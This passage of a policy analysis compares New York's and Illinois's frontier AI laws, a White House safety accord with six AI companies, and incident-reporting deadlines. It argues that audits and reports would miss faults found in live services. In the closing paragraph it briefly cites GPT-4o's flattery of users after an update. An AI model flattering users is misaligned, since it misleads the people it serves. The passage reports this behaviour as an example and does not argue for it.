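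New York requires less testing. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) specifies that a "substantially modified" model requires a new report. The duty to publish gives developers a reason to update their assessment, but does not require a new red-team exercise.

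Of the three US states with AI safety laws, which include California, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audit covers internal controls and governance. An auditor could therefore find, without attacking the model at all, that a company had followed its procedures properly.

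Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with model updates. If a model is changed at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and most of them would have had no audit of their own.

The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies provides for internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will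 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Both state laws give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The EU code allows between 2 and 15 days for an initial report, depending on the harm. Quick reports may help other companies because attackers who find a weakness in one system soon exploit it in others that share it, as Vassilev warns in NIST's announcement.

These rules focus on severe risks, so they would probably not have required a special check for GPT-4o's flattery. A rule about planned changes could not have caught the accidental return of Grok's old instructions, and Anthropic's misrouted requests involved no change to the model. Developers can catch faults like these only by testing and monitoring the live service more often than any of the rules require.
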